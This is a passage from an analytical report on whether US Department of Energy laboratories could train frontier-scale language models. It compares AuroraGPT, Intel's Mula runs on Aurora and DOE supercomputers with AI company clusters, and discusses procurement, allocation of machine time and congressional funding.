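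The newer run in Foreman's slides trained a model with only 2 billion parameters, but on 7 trillion tokens. That comes to the same 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the project had not increased its training computation. It did use more nodes, 256 in one run and 520 in another, and both runs stayed stable to the end, which would matter for training anything larger.

The quality of the models is hard to judge. Argonne has published loss curves, which show prediction errors falling during training, but neither set of slides nor the case study gives benchmark scores for AuroraGPT. The laboratory is well equipped to produce them, since its evaluation group helped make a test of 4,425 astronomy questions. Thakur's slides report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on that test. Given its size and training, AuroraGPT would probably have done badly against Claude, but a general benchmark would at least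 have shown whether it equalled Llama 2.

By September 2025, Argonne's inference service offered four versions of AuroraGPT. Judging by their names, developers had post-trained at least some of them on example answers and on preferences between answers. The service had about 30 models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so a scientist who wanted the best answer had little reason to pick AuroraGPT. The model was still available in May 2026, according to Business Wire.

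Argonne's attention may have moved elsewhere by then. In the 2026 talk *Agentic AI & Science*, the project's co-leader, Ian Foster, presented the laboratory's part in the Genesis Mission. He described teams from across the laboratories that build models for fusion, the power grid, particle accelerators and other specific fields. Argonne leads the consortium that supports these teams. Most of these models are small, specialised foundation models for science.

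### Intel's models on Aurora

The most detailed results from Aurora come from four engineers at Intel's Parallel Computing Lab in India. In April 2026, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues described a family of models called Mula in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*. They wrote their own training library and thanked Argonne for access to the machine. Intel has an interest in showing that its GPUs can train language models, and the work is better evidence about Aurora than about the abilities of Argonne's staff.

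They trained two models on 4 trillion tokens each, using 3,072 of Aurora's GPU tiles (each GPU has two). Mula-1B is an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. Mula-7B-A1B is a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active, so each model needed about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The mixture-of-experts model was clearly better, and matched the ordinary model's final average benchmark score after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the run.

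The engineers chose the design and the data so they could check their results against OLMoE, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, Mula-7B-A1B scored 47.3 percent and OLMoE 50.5. Random guessing would score 25, and Mula-1B scored 25.9. Over nine benchmarks, Mula-7B-A1B averaged 67.0 and OLMoE 68.5. OLMoE had gone through the same dataset 1.3 times and Mula-7B-A1B only once, which could explain much of the difference. The two models' scores were close at matching stages of training, which is good evidence that the new software was calculating correctly. Intel's best finished model on Aurora therefore roughly reproduced a small model from two years earlier.

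The larger Mula models were tests of scale. Mula-220B-A10B has 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. To fit it on the machine, the engineers divided its layers into eight pipeline stages and spread the experts within each layer over the 12 tiles of a node, a method called expert parallelism. They stopped training after 100 billion tokens, a fortieth as many as the small models were trained on, so this run took only 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The paper gives no benchmark scores for it and does not announce a release of any Mula model.

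When the engineers went from 384 tiles to 12,288, nearly a tenth of Aurora, scaling efficiency was about 90 percent, meaning that 32 times as many tiles did about 29 times as much work in the same time. This figure compares Aurora only with itself. It doesn't measure utilisation, because a machine could scale this well while using a small share of its peak speed at every size. As in the Oak Ridge test, the batch also grew with the number of processors.

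The paper describes how to handle hardware failures, which the Frontier study hardly discussed. A long run on thousands of processors has to continue when some of them fail. Intel's software starts each job with spare nodes, and if a node crashes, it restarts the job with a spare in its place. Some faulty nodes are harder to notice because they keep running but produce meaningless values, which would spread through the whole model within a step. The software therefore checks every processor's results and replaces any node that produces such values.

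It also keeps two complete saved copies of the run. Each new save overwrites the older one, so a crash during saving still leaves one copy intact. Smaller copies, containing only the parameters, let the engineers go back thousands of steps if training goes wrong. A laboratory planning a run of several months would need all of this, and now has a description of a system that trained on 4 trillion tokens using its own hardware.

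### The runs compared

The table applies the rule of six to the main runs. For the Frontier test it counts only the ten iterations.

| Run (year reported) | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, largest (2023) | Oak Ridge | 22.4 billion | 257 billion | 3.5 × 10^22 | Released |
| Trillion-parameter test (2023) | Oak Ridge | 1 trillion | about 33 million | 2 × 10^20 | No usable model |
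| MatGPT, largest (2024) | Oak Ridge | 6.7 billion | 15 billion | 6 × 10^20 | Released |
| AuroraGPT-7B (2025) | Argonne | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | On Argonne's inference service |
| AuroraGPT-2B (2025) | Argonne | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Loss curves only |
| Mula-7B-A1B (2026) | Intel, on Aurora | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Benchmark scores, no announced release |
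| Mula-220B-A10B (2026) | Intel, on Aurora | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 | Scaling test |

All seven together used about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI used more than that in 2020 to train GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens.

AI companies seldom publish how much computation they used to train their current models. The full trillion-parameter run that Dash and colleagues used as their example, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, gives a rough idea of the scale. AuroraGPT-7B used about 1/1,400 of that. Even if no company has used more than 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a laboratory would need more than 140 times the computation of its largest known language-model run to come within a factor of ten and count as frontier-scale.

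Groups outside the big companies have also started much larger training runs than the laboratories have. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data. That works out at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 30 times the compute used to train AuroraGPT-7B. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing power. Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December 2026.

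No laboratory appears to have announced a larger language-model training run of its own in 2026, though the weapons laboratories could have done one in secret. Genesis-Science-1 should be far larger, but a company, Arcee, is building it with help from DOE scientists.

The machines could handle larger runs than these. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes a weather model trained on Aurora in versions of 1 billion to 80 billion parameters. Training sustained about 10^19 operations a second on nearly the whole machine, according to Foreman's slides for the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. At that rate, Aurora would do all the arithmetic in AuroraGPT-7B's pretraining in a little over two hours. A language model might not run as efficiently, and no project gets all of Aurora for long, but AuroraGPT-7B used well under 1 percent of the nodes.

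AERIS is also the laboratories' best candidate here for the third standard, which requires a model to lead only on scientific tasks. According to the slides, its medium-range forecasts beat those of a leading conventional system, and it stayed stable in simulations of up to 90 days. The slides describe it as competitive with GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, rather than better.

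## How large is the computing gap?

The laboratories have so far trained language models much smaller than their computers could handle, so those models are a poor guide to what the machines can do. A machine's capacity for training depends on how many operations it performs each second at the precision developers use, how much of that speed a real run achieves, and how long one project can use the machine. Each supercomputer DOE now runs has less than a tenth of the peak speed of the largest company site. Solstice, due at Argonne in 2027, would have about a third of the peak speed that site had in March 2026.

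### Why a Top500 rank misleads

DOE machines rank near the top of the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. In the November 2026 edition, the Chinese machine LineShine came first, followed by DOE's El Capitan (at Livermore), Frontier and Aurora, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). No AI company had a machine in the top five.

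The ranking uses a test called Linpack, in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits each. Many simulations need that precision because they run through millions of steps, and a rounding error in one step carries over into the next. Language models need much less. Developers usually train them with 16-bit numbers, which carry only two or three digits in the most common format, bfloat16. This is enough because the correction to each parameter already varies with the passages in the batch, and rounding adds little to that noise.

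The area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so a 64-bit multiplier needs about 40 times the area of a bfloat16 one. Designers who care mainly about AI fill the chip with small multipliers, leaving little room for large ones. Equinox, a new Argonne machine with about 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, would have only about a fifth of Frontier's peak speed at 64 bits, but about 1.6 times its peak speed at 16 bits.

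LineShine has no GPUs, only 13.8 million cores on general-purpose processors (Morgan, 2026, *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*). It beat El Capitan on Linpack by 21.5 percent, but this is weak evidence that anyone could train a larger model on it than on El Capitan.

The list is also voluntary. Morgan knows of two other Chinese machines of similar size whose owners have not entered them, and most AI companies stay out too. Only 27 of the 500 systems in the November list were new, the lowest number in its history, although companies were building data centres faster than ever. Germany's JUPITER, in fifth place, has 23,536 GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation. State of AI's *COMPUTE INDEX* lists 200,000 GPUs of the same generation at Colossus 1, a Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

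### Exaflops at four bits

Manufacturers' figures, by contrast, overstate AI speed. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, but the term doesn't specify the precision of the numbers. Nvidia rates its B200, a Blackwell GPU, at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, twice that with 8-bit numbers and four times that with 4-bit numbers. It often doubles the 4-bit figure again for "sparsity", a shortcut that works only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern. The advertised speed can therefore be eight times the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed.

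A headline figure of 5,000 exaflops for Solstice would require each of its 100,000 GPUs to perform 5 × 10^16 operations a second. That is more than twice what a Blackwell GPU can do even at 4 bits with sparsity. It matches the 4-bit speed that Nvidia advertises for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so the figure makes sense only if Solstice gets newer chips. Lockwood's notes on the Genesis Mission list Solstice with Blackwell B200s. With those chips, its 16-bit peak would be about 225 exaflops, less than a twentieth of the headline figure. Rubin chips would less than double that peak, because most of their improvement is at low precision.

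Four-bit numbers are useful mainly for running a finished model. Training makes very small changes to the parameters, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, too few to record those changes. Even in bfloat16, a correction smaller than about 1/500 of a parameter's value is lost to rounding. Training software therefore keeps a second, more precise copy of every parameter and adds the corrections to that. This is why Dash and colleagues counted six bytes for each parameter on Frontier, two for the 16-bit copy and four for the 32-bit one.

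Some companies now do much of their training at 8 bits, which doubles the peak speed of recent chips. Frontier's GPUs are too old to gain from this. Comparing machines at 16 bits is reasonable, but it slightly understates the advantage of newer ones.

### The machines side by side

The evidence for the size of OpenAI's training cluster comes from the company and its supplier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that the run was OpenAI's largest so far and took place at its Stargate site in Texas.

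Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, named the chips as Grace Blackwell in a post on X on 6 September 2026. It was unclear whether his "100K+" referred to GPUs or to Nvidia's 72-GPU racks; 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) concluded that he almost certainly meant GPUs, and Brockman's statement confirms it. Huang had an interest in advertising a big customer, but Brockman's account doesn't depend on his.

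The research group Epoch AI converts the different chips at the largest sites into "H100 equivalents". The H100 is Nvidia's main AI chip from before Blackwell, with a peak of just under 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. The table also gives peaks in 16-bit operations a second. Each DOE peak is the number of processors multiplied by the manufacturer's 16-bit rate without sparsity, and the company peaks are converted from H100 equivalents.

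| Machine | Place | Processors | 16-bit peak (operations a second) | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 37,632 AMD MI250X (two GPUs in each) | 1.4 × 10^19 | 15,000 | Running |
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 5.3 × 10^19 | 54,000 | Running |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 4.4 × 10^19 | 44,000 | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000 AMD MI355X | 2.5 × 10^19 | 25,000 | Opened November 2026 |
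| Equinox | Argonne | About 10,000 Nvidia B200 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 23,000 | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 2.3 × 10^20 | 230,000 | Due in 2027 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Due around 2028 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI, Memphis | 150,000 Nvidia H100 and 50,000 H200 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 200,000 | Running |
| Astra's training cluster | OpenAI, Texas | Over 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell | Over 2.5 × 10^20 | Over 250,000 | Running |
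| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | Amazon's Trainium chips | 6.8 × 10^20 | 690,000 | Running (size in March 2026) |

Lux is the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to open, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* also lists machines that the table leaves out, including Doudna at Berkeley and ALCF-4, another Argonne system.

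The first five machines in the table add up to about 160,000 H100 equivalents, less than a quarter of New Carlisle's total, and they are split among three laboratories. Training a model at one site is much easier, because the processors have to exchange corrections constantly. Lux is about as powerful as one of the two clusters of 24,576 H100s that Meta described in March 2024.

The gap in power use is similar. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, said in Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* that DOE's earlier supercomputers used 30 to 50 megawatts. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site, at 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. New Carlisle follows with 1,037, OpenAI's Texas site with 824 and Meta's Prometheus with 676.

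These estimates of company sites are less certain than DOE's own specifications, and trackers can disagree widely. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from a venture capital firm, listed only about 110,000 GPUs going into Colossus 2, and that many would need far less than 1,246 megawatts. It counted just over 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs in operation worldwide in mid-2026. OpenAI alone used more than that for Astra, so the index probably lags well behind actual construction.

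The newer machines have some advantages that peak speed doesn't measure. A trillion-parameter model in training needs at least 219 of Frontier's GPUs but would fit on 49 of Lux's, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia's racks also link 72 GPUs at high speed, while a node on Frontier links eight. These differences let engineers split a model into fewer pieces and keep more of the traffic on fast connections, which usually makes good utilisation easier to reach.

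### How long a training run would take

The time for a run follows from three numbers:

time = training computation ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure. Frontier has 75,264 GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 1.915 × 10^14 operations a second, for a total of 1.44 × 10^19. Utilisation of 35 percent is plausible, since it is close to what Dash and colleagues measured there for very large models. At that rate, Frontier would perform about 5 × 10^18 useful operations a second and finish the training run in 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days.

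That is close to the low end of Lockwood's estimate of three to six months. The high end is also realistic, since training Llama 3.1 would take 170 days at the FORGE benchmark's 18 percent.

Lockwood compared this with 54 days on Meta's own computer, but that number seems to be a mistake. In Meta's paper on the model, 54 days is a period over which the company counted hardware failures, not the whole run. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s at about 40 percent utilisation, so the full run would have taken around 68 days. Lockwood's conclusion about Frontier still holds, because it depends only on Frontier's speed.

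Lockwood's comparison also illustrates the problem with the Top500. He estimated Meta's computer at about 0.95 exaflops at 64 bits, below Frontier's Linpack score of 1.35. At 16 bits, Meta's machine had a peak of 16 exaflops, slightly more than Frontier's, and Meta was free to build another one.

The largest training runs are now far bigger than Llama 3.1's. Outside researchers have estimated that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Frontier would need 1,150 days, a little over three years, for a run of that size. At the same utilisation, El Capitan would take about a year, and Lux or Equinox about two years. Aurora has a higher peak speed than any of them, but the AERIS weather model sustained only about a fifth of that peak on Aurora. At that speed, Aurora would need 19 months.

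With 100,000 B200s, Solstice would have a peak of 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP per second and could complete the run in 73 days at 35 percent utilisation, or 64 days at 40 percent. The same run would take three years on Frontier.

It is unclear whether Argonne could reach 35 percent on 100,000 GPUs. In those 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, Solstice would have one about every half hour. OpenAI's run shows that engineers can manage this, but the largest language-model test on Aurora was run by Intel's engineers and used only about a tenth of the machine. A laboratory's first attempt at this scale would probably take longer than calculated.

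### How much of the gap Solstice would close

Solstice would have about as many GPUs as OpenAI had used in its largest training run as of September 2026. It would be nearly 16 times as powerful as Frontier and more than four times as powerful as Aurora. A laboratory that could use all of Solstice for three months could no longer reasonably claim that its computer was too small to train a competitive model.

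But DOE still has to build the 100,000-GPU cluster, which Gil told Power Magazine was planned for 2027. According to Air Street Press's index, roughly 80 percent of the Grace Blackwell GPUs in the projects it tracked were still only announced in mid-2026. That share is probably too high because the index lags, but it is a reason to treat 2027 as a target rather than a firm date.

The companies are also still building. Huang said that OpenAI had another 400,000 GPUs "coming online next". According to Epoch AI's figures, the largest known site had 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026, so the record grew about 3.8 times a year. Part of this growth comes from better chips. The record for electrical power at one site has grown only about 2.3 times a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

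Solstice's 230,000 H100 equivalents would have made it the largest site in the world in the spring of 2025. If it opens in full at the end of 2027, it will be more than two and a half years behind the companies. Even if the capacity of the world's largest site grows only 2.3-fold a year, with no further gain from better chips, that site would by then have about 3 million H100 equivalents, 13 times as many as Solstice.

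Public clusters fell further behind private ones from 2019 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Their total computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. The private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 to 80 percent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and Epoch AI has since retired it. But the difference in growth rates is so large that the trend would have to be badly wrong for the public sector to have kept up.

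The relevant comparison for a frontier-scale model is with the largest training runs, which don't use every chip at a site. OpenAI has not published Astra's training computation. If the run used 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, it took about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the computation used in the company's largest runs would have grown by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The assumed length of the run has little effect on this factor, which would be 3.2 for 60 days and 3.8 for 180.

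On that estimate, a run in late 2026 needs about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to come within a factor of ten of Astra and count as frontier-scale. Lux could do it in about three months and Frontier in a little over five, if one project had the whole machine. The laboratories may therefore already have just enough computing power to pretrain a frontier-scale model. Solstice could do the same run in ten or eleven days.

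The threshold for frontier scale is rising, however. A 90-day run on all of Solstice would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the companies' largest runs keep growing 3.4 times a year from Astra's level, that run would stop being frontier-scale around the middle of 2028. If another company has already done a run twice as large as Astra's, that date comes about seven months earlier. Solstice could then do frontier-scale training only briefly, or not at all if it opened late. But limits on chips, electricity and money could also slow growth, and Solstice would then remain useful for longer.

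Trial runs, failed runs and post-training would also need computation. Developers train many smaller models to choose a design and a mixture of data, and Brockman said that "so much of the compute" for Astra went into safety and alignment. If this other work needed twice as much computation as a pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the whole project would occupy all of Solstice for more than seven months. Better methods might reduce the total. But Lockwood objected to using Frontier because scientific work could not run in the meantime, and that objection would apply to Solstice too.

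The companies can't devote their whole sites to training either. Brockman put OpenAI's users at a billion, and answering their questions takes processors that could otherwise train the next model. Lockwood quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that Microsoft turned away customers who wanted raw GPUs for training because demand for running models was so high. A laboratory would have far fewer users to serve, so the size of company sites somewhat overstates the companies' advantage in training.

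DOE has not said that it wants to use Solstice for a frontier-scale run. According to Power Magazine, Gil plans to use the new machines to train surrogate models on the department's scientific data and to customise companies' frontier models for science. Both kinds of work could make good use of 100,000 GPUs without any single job needing the whole machine for months.

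## How fast can the department buy machines, and who gets to use them?

Oak Ridge invited companies to bid on Frontier in 2018, and the machine first appeared on the Top500 in June 2022. The computation used in OpenAI's largest training runs seems to have grown by a factor of about 3.4 a year. At that rate, a frontier-scale model would need more than 130 times as much computation after four years. DOE got Lux much faster by leasing a commercial system instead of buying a custom one. But the department usually divides its big machines among dozens of projects, and it depends on Congress for money every year.

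### How Oak Ridge bought Frontier

A large DOE purchase needs a series of formal approvals, which the department calls critical decisions. For the first, officials establish a "mission need", meaning scientific work that existing machines can't do. The second approves a general approach and a range of costs. Later decisions fix the budget and schedule, allow the laboratory to start spending on the machine, and confirm that it works. Reviewers from outside the project examine it along the way.

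DOE also funded research by the likely bidders. In 2017 its PathForward programme gave six companies, including AMD, Cray, Intel and Nvidia, $258 million over three years to develop processors, memory and networks for exascale computers. The companies had to cover at least 40 percent of the total cost.

The request for proposals, issued jointly with Argonne and Livermore, followed in April 2018. Such a request sets technical requirements and includes test programs, many based on real simulation codes. Bidders have to predict how fast their machine will run each program, often on chips they haven't finished designing. In May 2019, DOE announced that Cray and AMD had won the contract, which was worth more than $600 million.

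Frontier's cabinets arrived in the second half of 2021. Before accepting a machine, a laboratory checks that every part works, that the test programs run at the promised speeds, and that the system keeps running for weeks under a realistic load. Frontier opened fully to users in April 2023, five years after Oak Ridge asked for bids. In those five years, OpenAI went from having released no GPT models to selling access to GPT-4.

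### What the wait buys

The main benefit of the department's slower buying is a lower price. Lockwood, who wants DOE to buy faster, concedes that doing so costs more for the same performance than the department's "belt-and-suspenders" approach. AI companies pay the extra because they expect a machine to be worth more if it arrives sooner.

Long contracts can also leave the vendor with some of the cost of failure. In 2015 Argonne ordered Aurora from Intel for delivery in 2018. Intel cancelled the processor, and DOE changed the order to a much larger, exascale computer due in 2021. Aurora opened to researchers in January 2025. In 2021 Intel warned investors of a $300 million write-off in its federal business, which analysts linked to Aurora. The government avoided some of the expense, but Argonne's scientists waited seven years longer than planned for the machine.

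The third benefit is a machine suited to simulation. Years of joint work with vendors produced processors with fast 64-bit arithmetic and gave scientists time to rewrite their codes. Language models gain almost nothing from either. Lockwood asks what Oak Ridge would have lost by insisting on delivery in 2020, or by starting in 2020 and choosing products that were nearly ready. The answer is debatable for simulation, because an earlier Frontier would have been slower. For AI training, DOE would have done better to buy whatever was on the market.

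DOE also has less influence over vendors than it once did. Lockwood noted that four customers supplied almost half of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024. Nvidia was then taking in about $30 billion a quarter, so each of the four spent nearly $3.5 billion on average in three months. The Office of Science's entire computing programme gets about $1.1 billion a year, so Nvidia has little commercial reason to design a chip around DOE's needs.

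Lockwood's example of private speed is Colossus, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis in 2024. It went from first rack to first job in less than three weeks. Comparing that with Frontier's four years is misleading, because the three weeks exclude finding a site, ordering chips and arranging power. xAI says the whole construction took 122 days. At Oak Ridge, Frontier took more than half a year just to get from cabinet delivery to the Top500 list.

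Most of the difference came from the choice of project. xAI bought 100,000 chips that Nvidia was already selling, put them in a disused appliance factory, and ran gas turbines while it waited for a bigger grid connection. It needed no votes in Congress and had no old simulation codes to support. Environmental groups complained that it was running the turbines without air permits, which would be very hard for a federal laboratory to do. Industry was also faster in a more ordinary comparison. Lockwood says Oak Ridge took four years to go from hundreds of petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) to an exaflop, while Microsoft took less than two.

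### The shared-investment deals

The Genesis Mission machines came instead from partnerships between government and industry. "We just say, let's make a business deal that works for industry and government," Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a conference in May 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Wright said such partnerships avoided "a long process" and that the government would no longer design or build the biggest new machines.

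The terms are clearest for Lux. Gina Tourassi, who runs computing at Oak Ridge, told GovCIO Media that the laboratory leases the machine. Oak Ridge operates it and provides the data, space, power and cooling. AMD, which is building Lux with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oracle, values it and its larger successor, Discovery, at $1 billion combined. That total includes private investment, according to Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity*, though Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, calls it a deal with DOE.

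In return, the companies get computing power, a place to put the machines, and advertising. When DOE announced the Oak Ridge machines in October 2025, an official said the companies would provide hardware and capital, the department would host the computers, and the two sides would share the computing power. A site with electricity and cooling is valuable when data centres are waiting years for grid connections. Kyle Lamb of VAST Data, a storage company that has worked with DOE, told Fierce Network that the laboratories are a "proving ground" where vendors can show commercial customers that their systems work at a very large scale. Lamb used to be an engineer at Los Alamos, so he knows both sides, but his company benefits from the arrangement.

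Shared machines are less useful to a laboratory than their size suggests. If the companies kept half of Solstice, a run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly five months instead of 73 days.

The ownership of the Argonne machines is less certain. Lockwood's notes describe Solstice, like Lux, as an Oracle cloud supercomputer, which suggests a lease, but they don't describe Equinox that way. DOE probably could not afford to buy Solstice outright. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so Solstice's 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting the network and the building. The department's 2027 request to Congress was $1.2 billion for Lux, Equinox and Solstice together. Either the companies are paying for most of Solstice or DOE will pay for it over many years.

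It is also unclear whether rival companies had a chance to bid. Wright's remarks suggest that DOE negotiated directly with chosen partners, though he did not say so outright. Without competing bids, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government got a good price, and the company's share of the computing time makes that price harder to work out.

The new approach is faster, but its schedules have slipped too.

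| Machine | Agreement announced | Planned opening | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 2015 | 2018 | Opened January 2025, as a much larger machine |
| Frontier | May 2019 | 2021 | On the Top500 in June 2022, fully open April 2023 |
| Lux | October 2025 | Early 2026, later July 2026 | Opened November 2026 |
| Equinox | October 2025 | First half of 2026 | Apparently not open by 20 November 2026 |
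| Solstice | October 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Discovery | October 2025 | 2029 for users | Not yet due |

Lux took about 13 months from announcement to opening, and it entered the Top500 in 14th place. It opened four months later than Tourassi had expected in May. Equinox must have missed its date by a similar margin, if Amir is right that Lux was the first Genesis supercomputer to go live. Delays of a few months are common in the industry and would hardly matter for simulation, but the threshold for a frontier-scale model grows 3.4-fold a year, which means it rises by half in four months.

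DOE still buys some machines the traditional way. Oak Ridge asked for bids on Discovery in 2024 and expects to open it to users in 2029, and Frontier took about as long. AMD is supplying both Discovery and Lux to Oak Ridge, so the difference in delivery time comes mainly from what the laboratory ordered. Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery needs a new generation and has to serve simulation as well as AI. To train a competitive model, a laboratory would need machines like Lux but much larger, and would have to replace them every couple of years.

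### One model or dozens of projects

Once a machine is running, scientists compete for time on it. The largest programme, INCITE, allocates up to 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Researchers apply by early summer, panels judge the science and check that the software runs well on the machine, and the winners start in January. Several dozen projects share the time each year. A second programme serves DOE's own priorities, and laboratory directors allocate the rest.

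Computing time is usually measured in node-hours, with one node-hour being one node running for an hour. Aurora has 10,624 nodes, so it can provide about 93 million node-hours a year, before maintenance and breakdowns. At the speed the AERIS weather model reached, pretraining AuroraGPT-7B would take about 23,000 node-hours, or 0.025 percent of that total, which is too little for other users to notice.

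Training a 400-billion-parameter model, like the larger ones in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's plan for AuroraGPT, would take 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. That is about 5.3 million node-hours, or close to 6 percent of the machine's node-hours for the year. Argonne could find that much time for a high-priority project without closing the machine to other users.

A frontier-scale run, however, would take 19 million node-hours on Aurora, or 21 percent of the machine's year. This uses a late-2026 threshold of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which assumes that GPT-6 Astra took ten times that. If the run were charged only to INCITE, it would use 35 percent of the programme's share. If 40 projects otherwise divided that share equally, 14 of them would get no time. Trial runs and post-training would displace more projects. Matching Astra's pretraining would take all of Aurora for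 more than two years.

The computing centres also run their machines to suit many small users. Argonne and Oak Ridge normally stop even a very large job within a day so the next can run. A team training a model would have to either save its work and rejoin the queue each time, or persuade the laboratory to reserve thousands of nodes for months. Intel's work on Aurora shows that engineers can handle the saving and restarting. Getting the reservation is harder, because it would take time from fusion or climate researchers who won it in open competition.

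DOE could change these rules. In March 2020 it joined other agencies and companies in a consortium that reviewed proposals for COVID-19 research within days and gave the winners time on Summit, then its fastest machine. Lockwood recommends something similar for AI, with quick decisions, less oversight and more tolerance of failure. He also wants AI experts from outside government research to judge the proposals, so that laboratories don't waste time on ideas that industry already knows are flawed. This would probably improve the choices, but many of those experts work for companies that would rather sell DOE a model than have it train its own.

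The case for giving one model months of machine time depends on how many scientists would use it afterwards. A strong model that served every field might make up for 14 lost projects, but one slightly worse than a model anybody can download would not, and a laboratory can't be sure in advance which it will get. So far DOE has continued its usual practice of sharing machines among many fields. Lux opened with work ranging from nuclear fusion to weather prediction.

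### What Congress has agreed to pay

The Office of Science received $8.25 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. About $1.1 billion of that went to the computing programme. For 2027 the president requested $7.14 billion, 13 percent less, which would leave computing almost unchanged but cut environmental research deeply.

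The Department of Energy (DOE) requested the $1.2 billion for the AI supercomputers separately, for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum that had received nothing in 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says the money would help acquire and operate the machines and improve the buildings they need. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang 2026) says the money would come from funds Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* instead says it would be moved from the Office of Science. The proposed cut to that office was similar, at $1.11 billion, which may explain the committee's wording. Zhang's account fits the documents better because it explains why the $1.2 billion was missing from DOE's overall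 total.

Both chambers rejected the request. The House bill gave the new office no money and raised the Office of Science to $8.53 billion. The Senate's draft allowed about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Neither bill had become law by late November, and a stopgap measure was holding the department's funding at its 2026 level until 11 December. That level is zero for the new office, and stopgaps generally forbid agencies to start new programmes.

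Companies have much more money to spend and don't have to wait for a vote. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, mostly on data centres and their equipment. At that rate it would spend the rejected $1.2 billion in six days and the Senate's $467.8 million in less than three. A laboratory wouldn't need to match Meta's whole budget, since much of it pays for serving users. But a programme whose budget is set each winter for that year can't easily order chips two years ahead.

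### The $5 billion and the relabelling dispute

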